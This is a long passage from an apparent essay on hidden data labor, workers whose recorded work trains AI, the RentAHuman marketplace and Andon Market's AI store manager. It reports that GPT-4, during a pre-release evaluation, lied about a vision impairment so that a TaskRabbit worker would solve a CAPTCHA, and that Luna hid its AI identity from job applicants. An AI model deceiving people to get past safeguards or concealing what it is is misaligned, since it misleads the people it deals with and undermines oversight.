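Knowledge was only part of the difference. Google's engineers had one employer, colleagues they could easily reach, and skills the company needed. Figure Eight's workers were contractors in many countries, including Venezuela and Indonesia, and the platform could offer their tasks to someone else.

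Data workers who know their client often still have little power. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers, some of whom knew they were working on Google products. Their median pay was $15 an hour. Of the respondents, 54% worried about AI contributing to surveillance, and 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs. Dias reports that Google ended its contract with Appen after American data workers demanded a raise from $10 to $14 an hour.

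Workers at Sama knew they were labeling footage from Meta's smart glasses. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* reports that they spoke out about seeing bank card details, sexual acts and people undressing. Their accounts led to an inquiry by the British data regulator, a Kenyan investigation and an American class action. Meta also ended its partnership with Sama, which gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of layoffs. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, while a Kenyan workers' organization said the real reason was that the workers had spoken out. The workers could alert regulators because they knew whose footage it was, but this knowledge did not protect their jobs.

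### Secrecy before software

Employers hid the purpose of work long before software assigned it. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on enriching uranium for the first atomic bombs. In one of the plants, young women watched dials and turned knobs to keep the needles within a set range. Most learned what they had been making only when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. They could evidently do their part of the job very well without understanding the whole. Kenneth Nichols, an army engineer who helped run the project, wrote in his memoir that these operators beat trained scientists in a production contest because the scientists kept stopping to investigate small fluctuations.

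The women at Oak Ridge could not refuse on grounds of conscience either, but they knew they were working for their own government's war effort, and they worked side by side. The secret required fences, guards and constant warnings not to talk, and it lasted only until the war was nearly over. A platform can hide a client by leaving its name off a web page. This takes so little effort that a platform can do it for ordinary commercial work as well as for a wartime weapon, and the workers may never find out who the client was.

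Tighanimine and colleagues also doubt that AI's hidden labor is new. They compare data workers to early coal miners, who were badly paid and unorganized until they formed unions that helped shape labor law. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because the miners, unlike these data workers, knew what they were producing and who owned the mine.

All this fits authority by proxy, since clients and platforms choose what to hide from workers. Software mainly makes it cheaper and easier to extend that secrecy to workers in many countries.

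### Who is responsible when the worker doesn't know

Labeling images for the Pentagon is legal, so Maven raised moral questions for its workers rather than criminal ones. The law matters when software directs a harmful plan and a person unknowingly carries out one piece of it. That situation has become less hypothetical now that AI agents can post job listings for people.

If a human made the plan, the old English doctrine of innocent agency treats that person as the perpetrator and the person who unknowingly carried it out as an instrument. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives the example of *Saunders and Archer*, in which a man handed his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but not the wife.

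Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as an act, so a worker's liability depends largely on what the worker knew. A mistaken belief that the work is lawful can also be a defense. That defense is weaker for a worker who notices that something looks wrong and carries on, because courts may treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they had known it.

Current law does not treat an AI system as a person or as capable of criminal intent. If a user asked the system to arrange the crime, the user is responsible, like the husband with the apple. But if the system commits a crime that nobody wanted or foresaw while pursuing a lawful goal, the user, the developer and the worker may all lack the state of mind that a conviction requires. Krook calls this a "responsibility gap", a term that Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm by machines whose behavior their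 makers can't predict. Task fragmentation widens the gap, because each worker may see only a piece that looks harmless. Authority by proxy also helps less here than it did with Amazon's quotas, because no human chose the harmful plan.

Krook proposes reforms that include strict liability, which requires no proof of intent. It would apply to users and workers when a risk is common knowledge, and to developers for public harm and systemic risks. Users who knowingly bypassed an AI system's safeguards would commit a separate offense. Krook considers holding AI systems themselves responsible but finds this impractical.

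Strict liability makes sense for developers, who can test their systems and buy insurance, but it is much harder to justify for workers. A worker paid 50 cents for a task that doesn't name the client can't investigate that client, and could easily become the crumple zone that Elish described. If whoever withheld the task's purpose were liable instead, clients and platforms would have a reason to disclose it.

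## Workers whose recorded work trains their replacements

Some workers can see that their data might be used to train an AI system to do their jobs, because it records how they do them. These workers matter for the analogy with future AI because their situation shows that software that directs people can also collect the data a company needs to replace them.

The process often starts with ordinary supervision. A company records support chats, for example, to see how long agents take. The records also show how agents do the work, so a developer can use them to train a model to predict what a good worker would do next. At first the model only advises workers. If managers start to expect everyone to follow the advice, it becomes direction. When the model can do a task reliably by itself, the company no longer needs to pay someone to do it. A company can stop at any of these steps, and there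 is much better evidence for the first few than for the last.

Workers supply the data in two ways. Some of it is a by-product of the job, like the transcript of a support chat, and workers usually can't withhold it without refusing to work. Other data comes from tasks that exist only to produce it, such as filming yourself folding laundry for a fee, and workers can turn those tasks down. In *AI, Uber, and the Great Digital Labor Convergence*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli argues that Uber has moved from the first kind toward the second. He says the company long used data from drivers' idle time to improve surge pricing, navigation and computer vision, and only later began to pay drivers for data tasks.

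### Learning from the best support agents

The best-studied example is a tool for customer-support agents. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) examined 3 million chats by 5,172 agents who answered technical questions for a large American software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. The company introduced the tool mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter, two years before ChatGPT. The tool ran on GPT-3, an early large language model, and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions.

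The company already measured how long each chat took and whether it solved the customer's problem, and paid agents bonuses for meeting targets. Managers estimated that these bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay. The firm that built the tool trained it on past chats labeled with similar outcomes and gave extra weight to top performers' chats. The measures managers used to reward agents thus also determined which agents the model would imitate.

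Agents got the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The tool raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by 30%, and agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

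The newcomers also began to write more like the experts. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between the chats of low-skilled and high-skilled agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61. Chats by the same agent in different months scored only 0.67, so the increase is larger than it looks. A shift in what customers asked about could explain some of it.

The tool spread the best agents' know-how to their colleagues, but the agents who had supplied much of it gained the least. They may also have lost leverage, because a company has less reason to pay extra for experience when a newcomer can catch up in two months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no data on individual pay. Managers believed that some agents' bonuses had gone up, but warned that companies often raise targets when too many people meet them. If that happened, agents who ignored the tool's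 suggestions might struggle to meet the higher targets, which would make the suggestions hard to refuse.

The tool mostly helped newcomers. Agents with less than six months' experience quit about 40% less often when they had it, though the company may have given it to people it expected to stay. Customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often. During software outages, when the suggestions disappeared, agents who had used the tool still worked faster than before they got it, so they had learned something. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, had similar results. Chats were shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but Alibaba's tool seemed to disrupt the work of the best agents.

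The economists roughly calculated that the support company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. It is unknown whether the company cut any jobs, and faster service might have led more customers to ask for help. In slides for a September 2024 talk, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still expected total demand for human customer service to fall.

### Menus, laundry and robotaxis

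In October 2025 Uber announced a pilot in which American drivers could opt in to "digital tasks" between trips. They could record themselves speaking in a particular language or accent, take specific photos, or upload documents. Submitting a menu in a foreign language paid up to $1, according to Fortune (2025).

DoorDash followed with Tasks on March 19, 2026. Some tasks are close to delivery work, such as photographing a hotel entrance so that later couriers can find it. A separate app pays couriers to film themselves washing dishes or folding clothes, or to record conversations in Spanish. Lung (2026) reports in *DoorDash's New Paid Tasks Turn Couriers into AI and Robot Trainers* that DoorDash uses the recordings to evaluate its own AI models and those of its partners. The Next Web (2026) notes that robotics companies need this kind of footage of ordinary chores. DoorDash advertises access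 to 8 million couriers and more than 2 million completed tasks, or about one task for every four couriers, so this work is still a small addition to delivery.

Uber plans to spend $10 billion to deploy 120,000 driverless taxis, TechSpot reports. Its deals include $300 million for the carmaker Lucid, which is to supply at least 20,000 vehicles, and $300 million for 10,000 vehicles from Rivian, according to S&P Global (2026).

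The evidence that drivers are training their own replacements is weak. Uber said that the digital tasks had nothing to do with its robotaxi partnerships. Axios' *Uber wants drivers to train AI in their free time* (2025) notes that the clients of Uber's data business include two self-driving companies, Aurora and Tier IV, and concludes that drivers are effectively helping to train robots to drive. That may be true of some tasks, but none of those Uber announced, such as photographing menus, has an obvious connection with driving.

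Another of Uber's plans would link drivers' work much more closely to the training of their replacements. The company already collects road data with its own sensor-equipped cars, and its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, wants to put sensors in drivers' cars too. "That is the direction we want to go eventually," Naga said, as quoted by TechRound. Every ordinary trip could then produce data for self-driving companies, and drivers would again supply it as a by-product of their work.

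Driverless cars reached Uber's customers before this plan did. *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026) reported on December 2, 2026, that passengers in Las Vegas could now get a car with nobody at the wheel. Uber and its partners had begun testing without safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area a week earlier, and they expect to open that service to the public in early 2027 (Gil, 2026, *Uber's Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area*). Drivers could therefore lose trips to robotaxis even if they refused every data task.

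Drivers have a few things in their favor. A robotaxi fleet costs a great deal up front, whereas Uber can meet extra demand with human drivers without buying any cars, so it will probably want people for busy hours for some time. Uber's interests also depend on who owns the robotaxis. *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026) attributes the company's unlikely alliance with the union to its rivalry with Waymo, Google's robotaxi company. Drivers can't count on Uber's support for long if its own fleet grows.

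### Recording keystrokes and hands

Meta recorded its staff specifically to train AI, without first using the recordings to supervise them. In April 2026 it announced the Model Capability Initiative, which would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on the work computers of its US employees (Roytburg, 2026). Meta said its models were good at research and coding but still had trouble with simple tasks like using dropdown menus. In a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, its technology chief described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. The employees who remain would then direct AI instead of being directed by it.

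Meta employees could not opt out of the recording at first. They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to replace them. By early June more than 1,500 had signed a petition against the software. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). The petition eventually collected more than 1,800 signatures.

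Later that month, Meta suspended the program after one of its engineers discovered that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. Washenko (2026) reported the suspension on June 22 in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. The program was still on hold two months later, and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if it returned, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the recordings.

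The protest won the pauses and exemptions, but the leak seems to have stopped the program. It is hard to know whether Meta would have given way on the rest without the leak. Like the Google employees who opposed Project Maven, Meta's staff had scarce skills and a story that journalists wanted to cover.

Robot developers need recordings of hands at work. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, for $90 a month. The company had told her three times to wear a head-mounted camera while she worked. She learned from NPR's reporter that the recordings were for training robots. Some other Indian workers sign up to be recorded because they are paid by the hour for it, so people can supply almost identical footage on very different terms.

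Telexistence, a Tokyo company with more than 300 robots in Japanese convenience stores, records its operators steering robots by remote control and uses the recordings to train robots that may one day need no operator. *Amazon just put AI into human-trained store robots. Is this the future?* (Owens, 2026) reports that in a recent test, the company's reviewers discarded 91 of 183 recordings of a simple block-picking task. In some of the discarded recordings, the operator picked up a block of the wrong color or the robot sat idle.

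Developers evidently need people to do the task carefully. This could give operators a little leverage, because a resentful operator can produce useless recordings without openly refusing. But a company can also hire people just to make recordings. Objectways, a data company in Karur, has built a mock three-bedroom house where employees film themselves chopping onions and doing other chores.

### The price of refusal

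Workers may find it hard to bargain over this data because, although a model can't learn a job without examples of people doing it, it rarely needs any particular person's examples.

Suppose a company employs 1,000 support agents at $20,000 a year each. If a model trained on their chats lets it handle the same work with 12% fewer hours, as in the customer-support study, it saves $2.4 million a year, before paying for the model. Now suppose that each time the training data halves, the saving shrinks by 5%, because hundreds of agents have answered the same common questions. (The 5%, like the payroll, is an invented figure.) The company's yearly loss then depends on how many agents withhold their chats:

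| Agents who refuse | Company's loss | Loss per refusing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $178 | $178 |
| 500 | $120,000 | $240 |
| 900 | $376,000 | $418 |
| 1,000 | $2,400,000 | $2,400 |

If one agent refuses to share their data, the company loses about 50 cents a day, which it would hardly notice and wouldn't negotiate over. If all the agents refuse, the company risks losing the whole saving, so it should be willing to pay them up to $2.4 million for their data. In practice they would have to settle for less, because at that price the company would have no reason to use the model.

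The hardest part of a data strike is getting the last 100 of the 1,000 agents to join. With data from only those 100, the company keeps 84% of the saving, or about $2 million, so it could afford to offer each of them a bonus of a full year's pay to supply their data. An ordinary strike can hurt an employer even if a tenth of the staff keep working, but a data strike mostly fails if a tenth of the agents supply their data.

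This problem comes from the overlap between workers' data. If every agent's chats contained different information for the model to learn, each refusal would cost the company $2,400 and agents would not need to act together. Agents with rare knowledge are closer to that position. The support tool offered no suggestions on topics where it had too little data, so someone who knows how to fix an unusual payroll error has more to withhold than someone who resets passwords. Top performers also have some future leverage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that these agents followed the tool's suggestions more over time, and warned that later models might be worse at new problems if the best agents stopped coming up with their own solutions.

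Joint refusal faces other obstacles. A company may already have years of recorded chats, and refusing to supply new ones doesn't remove the old ones from the model. The company may also be able to buy similar data elsewhere. Workers' interests differ too, since newcomers gain the most from a support tool and the experts whose chats are most valuable gain the least. And the people who make the recordings may not be those whose jobs are at risk. Objectways trains robots to do repetitive industrial jobs for foreign clients, so a factory worker in Ohio might have a strong reason to stop a recording in Karur but no way to do so.

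### Contracts, data rights and payment

Unions are the obvious way to organize a joint refusal, and Hollywood's have gone furthest. After the strikes of 2023, the actors' union won a rule that studios must get an actor's consent, and pay, before creating a digital replica of that actor. The screenwriters' contract did not promise them payment when a company trained AI on their scripts. It only preserved their union's right to argue that such training was prohibited. This difference fits the arithmetic above, because a studio needs a famous actor's agreement to replicate that actor, but a model can learn to write dialogue without any one writer's scripts.

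Workers can also use data protection law. The GDPR lets them access their data and, in some circumstances, object to its use or have it erased. European regulators also doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring, because refusing an employer is risky. Meta would probably have found it harder to record its European staff without offering an opt-out. But these rights belong to individuals, and one agent who gets a thousandth of the training data erased gains some privacy but almost no bargaining power. To affect pay, many workers would have to use their rights together, as Uber drivers did when they pooled their trip records.

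Employers could also agree to terms in advance. Human Resources Director, the trade publication Owens writes for, advises employers who film staff to treat the filming as workplace monitoring and to settle in writing who owns the footage and whether the workers are paid for it. This would have helped Kirubakaran, who didn't know what the recordings were for.

The case for paying workers whose chats train an AI model is partly about efficiency. A good agent helps today's customer and also improves the model that will help thousands of others, but the bonus rewards only the help to today's customer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may need to reward people for contributing to training. One manager they interviewed said that some call centers already assign skilled agents to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones.

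Uber and DoorDash pay for data, but this doesn't give workers bargaining power. Uber decides what it pays for a menu, and a driver who thinks $1 is too little can only leave the task for another driver. Casilli warns drivers not to expect to earn much from this kind of work, since data labeling can pay as little as $6 a month in some countries.

### How many jobs this has automated

Nobody seems to have counted the jobs that companies have automated using their own workers' records. The closest evidence is about AI and employment in general. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found from American payroll data that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other jobs, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses occurred mainly where AI does tasks for people rather than helping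 people do them.

The decline could be consistent with the support study, in which newcomers benefited most. That study followed people who already had jobs, and a tool that makes each newcomer more productive may also let a company hire fewer of them. The payroll data don't show what any of the AI systems learned from, so they can't establish whether recorded work contributed to the decline. Economists also disagree widely about AI's overall effect on jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) cite forecasts ranging from dramatic displacement within a few years to modest effects over a decade, and attribute some of the disagreement to a lack of evidence about how labor markets absorb a new technology in its early stages.

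For physical work, replacing workers with robots looks further off in many places. In the Telexistence test, a model trained on recordings from the company's real robot failed every time in a simulator, partly because the simulated robot didn't match the real one. Cost is another barrier. One household robot on the market sells for $20,000, which would pay Kirubakaran's wages for more than 18 years, before counting electricity. The chief executive of Objectways, who sells the recordings, told NPR that he expects robots in India to cost more than people. The same recordings could be more of a threat to workers where wages are higher.

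Automation also leaves some work for people, though not always work they would choose. Former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's robotaxis, according to *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026). Waymo's cars also can't close a door that a passenger has left open, so the company has tried paying DoorDash couriers to shut it, for about $10 in one case that 404 Media reported.

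## RentAHuman: people hired as the hands of AI agents

When Waymo pays a courier to shut a car door, people at the company notice the problem and arrange the job. In early 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit evaluating GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, tested whether the model could find a person to help it get past an obstacle. The obstacle was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. GPT-4 requested help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model, which had instructions to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

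A researcher operated the website for GPT-4, so the model was far from hiring anyone by itself. Connecting a model to workers now takes much less effort. Anthropic's *Taskrabbit Booking Assistance* describes a tool that lets its model Claude look up Taskrabbit's services and generate a link.

RentAHuman, which opened on February 1, 2026, is a marketplace where AI agents hire people. The software engineers Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani founded it, and it took a day and a half to build, according to Becher's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026). Liteplo's profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator (*RentAHuman*) describes turning people into API endpoints. An API is the interface through which one program calls on another, so a program could call on a person as it would any other service.

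At Uber and Amazon, people decided what the business needed and used software to tell workers how to provide it, whereas on RentAHuman an agent could, in principle, decide for itself that it needs a person and what that person should do.

### How an agent hires a person

A developer connects an agent to the site, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link AI models to outside tools. The company's instructions for developers, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, show what the agent can then do and include picking up a package from a post office as an example task.

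The agent can search profiles by skill and hourly rate. It can message someone who looks suitable, hire them in one step, or post a "bounty", a public listing that people can apply to. The sample listing gives the address and package number, asks for someone with a valid ID, and offers $35 for about an hour's work. The agent reads the applications and accepts one, though a listing can have up to 500 places.

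The worker then runs the errand and sends proof, typically a photo with a time or location stamp. The site usually holds the payment in escrow, where neither side can spend it, until the agent or its owner approves the work. If the agent and owner do nothing, the money eventually goes to the worker automatically. The agent needs to know little about the process, because every reply from the site includes the next step.

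An agent can open an account with only a name and an email address, but paying without a person is harder. Becher describes agents that pay from their own digital wallets. According to the company's instructions, however, a standard account receives a checkout link, and for some bookings the human operator pays.

An agent can dispute the work, which freezes the payment until an administrator reviews it. This at least puts the decision before someone who can change it. A worker would have more trouble going to court. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognizes the hiring party as a person. The worker would have to find whoever was behind the account. The same search would be necessary if the errand turned out to be part of a crime, as it might be for data workers who don't know what their labels are for.

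### What workers have to prove

A human supervisor can check a cleaned floor in person, but an AI agent usually needs the cleaner to provide evidence that it is clean. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) is the most careful study of such demands for evidence. "Proof burden", which the posted price doesn't show, is everything a listing asks a worker to submit, reveal, use or do so that someone can check the work.

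YeckehZaare collected 981 public listings on May 31, 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. Removing advertisements, offers of services and posts that asked nobody to do anything left 779. Two coders read each listing and recorded whether it contained any of 13 requirements: 11 kinds of evidence, repeated checks, and action in the physical world. They also scored each listing from 0 to 5, and a third coder settled disagreements.

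A listing starts at the highest level in this table that it matches:

| Score | What puts a listing at this level | Share of listings with this final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No proof, or a brief written acknowledgment | 13.1% |
| 1 | A private written account of the work | 11.3% |
| 2 | A screenshot, photo or other evidence of the result | 12.5% |
| 3 | A video, a public post, use of the worker's account, proof of location, or a financial record | 6.9% |
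| 4 | Proof of identity, repeated checks, or physical action combined with certain other demands | 8.5% |
| 5 | Reached only by adding points | 47.8% |

It then gains one point each for asking for more than one kind of evidence, combining physical action with proof or repeated checks, and requiring the worker to post publicly or use an account. The maximum score is 5.

YeckehZaare calls a score of 4 or 5 "severe", and 56.2% of the listings scored that high. The word may make the result sound worse than it is. A listing that asks someone to photograph a shop front and include location data would get the maximum score, even though the errand might take five minutes. It starts at 4 because it requires physical action with a photo and proof of location. It gains one point for asking for two kinds of evidence and another for combining physical action with proof, and the total of 6 is capped at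 5. Requiring proof of identity is enough for a 4 by itself, though many ordinary employers check identity too. The coders also did not separate proof from the task itself, so a photo counts as proof even when taking it is the job.

The individual requirements are more informative than the scores, since the 438 listings that scored 4 or 5 contained 154 different combinations of requirements. Physical action appeared in 48.5% of listings, photo proof in 37.1%, proof of identity in 30.9%, use of an account in 24.4% and repeated checks in 19.4%. One $25 task might therefore require a photo and another identity documents. Requesters had already canceled more than half of the 779 listings, so these figures describe what they asked for, not what workers did.

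### Listings from agents and listings from people

The site attaches a label to each requester. YeckehZaare compared 72 listings whose label named or linked to an agent or bot with 676 that had a human label. If agents mainly need hands, they should ask for physical work more often, and they seemed to. Physical work was required in 75.0% of their listings, compared with 44.7% of those with a human label. The two groups' overall scores hardly differed, with 58.3% of agent listings and 55.9% of human listings scoring 4 or 5.

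YeckehZaare reasonably treats the comparison as exploratory. The agents' 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and a single name accounted for half of the listings. That name also accounted for most of the agents' listings that involved repeated checks. Such checks appeared in 38.9% of the agents' listings and 17.3% of the humans', but without that name, the figures were 8.3% and 16.6%.

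A broader measure counted listings that asked for at least one of physical action, proof of location and repeated checks. These made up 75.0% of the agents' listings and 55.3% of the humans', and the gap remained after that name was removed. But YeckehZaare chose this measure after seeing the data, which makes it easy to pick out a difference that arose by chance. The agents' listings also included far more research fieldwork, which tends to involve going somewhere. Without the fieldwork, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

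The labels may also be wrong. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings from February 20 and used account identifiers to determine how each was posted. Ninety-nine (32.7%) came through MCP or the site's API, and the rest through the web page. Yet 300 of the 303 requesters were labeled "human", including all 99 that used MCP or the API. The site openly advertises work for AI, but a worker who read the label then was no better informed about whether the requester was an AI than the TaskRabbit worker who had asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot.

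The 32.7% figure also doesn't measure the share of listings by autonomous agents, because a person can write a listing and send it through the API, and an agent can fill in the web page. One account posted 20 listings with a typical gap of 28 seconds, which strongly suggests that a program sent them, though a person may have come up with the tasks.

### Who was giving the orders

Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, tried to find work on the site in its first weeks. He earned nothing in two days, according to the headline of his article as republished by Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). According to Wilkins's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, Rogers offered his time for $20 an hour and then for $5, but no agent contacted him. He also applied to listen to a podcast and tweet about it for $10, and heard nothing.

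Then he applied to deliver flowers to Anthropic for $110 and got the job almost immediately. The job turned out to be a publicity stunt for an AI startup, so he ignored the follow-up message. By the next day the agent had sent him ten messages, sometimes only half an hour apart, asking whether he had delivered the flowers. It then wrote to his work email. Another task, putting up Valentine's Day flyers, was also an advertisement for an AI company. Becher, drawing on Rogers's article, reports that human founders were micromanaging bots that were supposed to be autonomous.

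This is mostly authority by proxy. People wanted publicity, and the agent checked on progress as a supervisor would. Tani told WIRED that people would love to have a "clanker" (a bot) as a boss, and Becher says an AI won't yell or play office politics. Rogers's agent did neither, but an agent can pester someone with almost no effort, while a human manager has to spend time sending ten reminders. RentAHuman's instructions now limit its own notification emails to one every four hours per person.

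Semafor reported a better example of an agent using its own initiative in February, when an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. Somebody had presumably told the agent to help with the convention, so the goal still involved authority by proxy, but the agent came up with the errand itself. That makes this case closer to the predicted future than anything Uber's app does.

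Such examples are hard to verify. In *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), Artificial Studio, a company that sells AI tools, gives a secondhand account of an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. Three people who had said that a bot called Memeothy hired them told the newspaper that they had approached the bot themselves, and the deals took place on X, not on RentAHuman. A researcher who downloaded the marketplace's data found that every profile showed zero bookings, but Tani told reporters that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. The figures might not be comparable, since the site handles bookings and bounties separately, but the gap is very large.

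The company has since broadened its pitch. Its home page in early December, *Hire humans for any task*, invites people to post tasks themselves and either pick a worker or let an AI agent pick one. Demand in similar markets looks weak. When YeckehZaare checked two smaller ones in August, one had no open listings and the other had four. RentAHuman shows fairly well how an agent could hire people, but is poor evidence that agents already direct many of them.

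### What a pair of hands can charge

In mid-February, about 518,000 people had registered on RentAHuman, and the site advertised about 11,000 listings, or one for every 47 people. Both numbers need some correction. Mehta and Deshkumar noticed that their 303 listings offered 12,049 places for workers in total, exactly the number of "bounties" on the home page that day, and concluded that the site was probably counting places rather than listings. If so, there were 47 people for each place, and far more for each listing.

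The reported number of people was probably too high. According to Artificial Studio, more than 400,000 of 500,000 profiles were duplicates. PointGuard AI's *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails* reports that a security flaw in March exposed 187,714 email addresses, when the site claimed almost 600,000 workers. If those addresses covered everyone, there were about 17 people per place, or nine if only 100,000 profiles were genuine. Even with nine, a worker who turned down a task or asked for more money would have been easy to replace.

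Some of the advertised pay was good. Semafor's examples include $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington and $100 an hour to play exhibition badminton. But the median in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample was $25 per worker, and Rogers could not find a taker at $5 an hour. High pay also isn't evidence that workers have leverage if the requester chose it for publicity.

There is a serious economic argument that pay for such work should rise. As machines get cheaper at everything else, the tasks they can't do limit how much gets done and so become more valuable. Suppose a finished job sells for $100 and needs an hour of machine work and an hour of human work. If the machine's hour costs $60, at most $40 is left to pay the human. If the machine's hour falls to $1, up to $99 is left.

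The $99 is only the most the buyer could pay. If 47 people are available and each would do the task for $15, the pay will be about $15, and the other $84 will go to the agent's owner or its customers. Pay gets close to $99 only when buyers have to compete for workers. The argument therefore holds only if the remaining human tasks are essential and few people can do them.

Cheap AI might create that scarcity by making many more projects worth doing. Liteplo's company predicts that AI will increase demand for human work, and it may be right. But based on the February figures, demand would have to grow 47-fold just to offer everyone on the site one task at a time. The supply of workers would also grow if, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, AI pushes many people into manual jobs. Workers could then have plenty of work but little bargaining power.

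Workers are more likely to be scarce for tasks tied to a place and time. One listing in February asked for someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Half a million profiles around the world don't help if only one person is nearby. If a missed delivery would cost the agent's owner $500, the worker could ask for a few hundred dollars if they knew what was at stake, but the listing might mention only the item and the address. Licensed electricians, or people whose signature the law requires, could also do well. But more than nine in ten of the early listings in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample allowed remote work, which opened them to competition from nearly everywhere.

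Workers could also create scarcity by refusing work together, as the drivers at Reagan National Airport did. That would be very hard on RentAHuman, because the people an agent hires for separate errands have no reason to meet. Staff who work under one AI manager over time, like those at Andon Market, at least know their colleagues.

Better robots would put a new ceiling on pay. If a robot can do the hour's work for $12, the buyer in the example won't pay a person $99, however few people are available, and anyone who needs $15 won't get the job. High pay would also give companies a reason to bring in robots sooner. Ignoring running costs, a $20,000 robot would pay for itself in about 200 hours if it replaced people paid $99 an hour, but would take more than 1,300 hours if they were paid $15. The period when the last human tasks pay very well could therefore be short.

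Some of the work on RentAHuman may help those robots arrive sooner. The company's Y Combinator profile lists recording household chores for robot training among the jobs it has handled. Its instructions also mention ongoing data-collection listings reserved for an operator called Figure, apparently the maker of humanoid robots. John Koetsier's *Figure's Billion-Dollar Bet* reports that Figure plans to spend $1 billion on data and computing over a year, and that people in 108 countries have already sent it 16 million videos of everyday tasks. Figure has paid them $15 million, or about 94 cents a video. Robots trained this way will probably be able to work in a tidy kitchen well before they can carry a sofa up a narrow staircase, so people should stay in demand for some physical jobs longer than for others.

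## Andon Market: a shop staff managed by a language model

At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, a few employees have worked under the same AI agent since April 2026, whereas most agents on RentAHuman hire strangers for single errands. The agent, Luna, runs on Anthropic's language model Claude, and staff can write to it or phone it. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents run real businesses, signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. It told Luna to open a store and make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who was often late, and Andon Labs did so.

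*A real-life Terminator* (The Star, 2026) quotes the company as writing that, to its knowledge, no AI boss had fired a human before. This leaves out rule-based systems such as Uber's, which the Dutch data protection authority found had deactivated drivers automatically as early as 2018. Unlike Luna, however, those systems could not discuss a worker's record with anyone.

Nearly everything known about the case comes from Andon Labs, which benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store except marketing the startup. This possible motive is a good reason to doubt the word "first", but less reason to doubt the details, many of which embarrass the company. An employee also confirmed the dismissal to Pirate Wires (2026).

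### How Luna hired people and ran the shop

Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. Some got an offer after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. Luna turned down computer science students who were curious about the project because they had no retail experience.

Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because mentioning it would confuse people and put off good candidates. Applicants who would be put off presumably want to know before they apply, even if withholding the information makes sense as a way to fill vacancies. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, makes a similar complaint about Andon Labs' other projects, objecting to experiments on people who have not opted in.

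Luna also set wages. Success, a business magazine, reports that Luna paid the women it hired $2 an hour less than the man. No other outlet seems to have confirmed this, and the article gives no reason for the gap, so experience might explain it. People who work in the same shop can compare their pay more easily than Uber drivers can.

Luna monitors the shop through security cameras. According to Success, Luna detected an employee looking at a phone during a slow hour and then updated the staff handbook. Luna both monitored the staff and wrote the rules, whereas Amazon's scanners can detect idling but people at Amazon decided what counts as idle.

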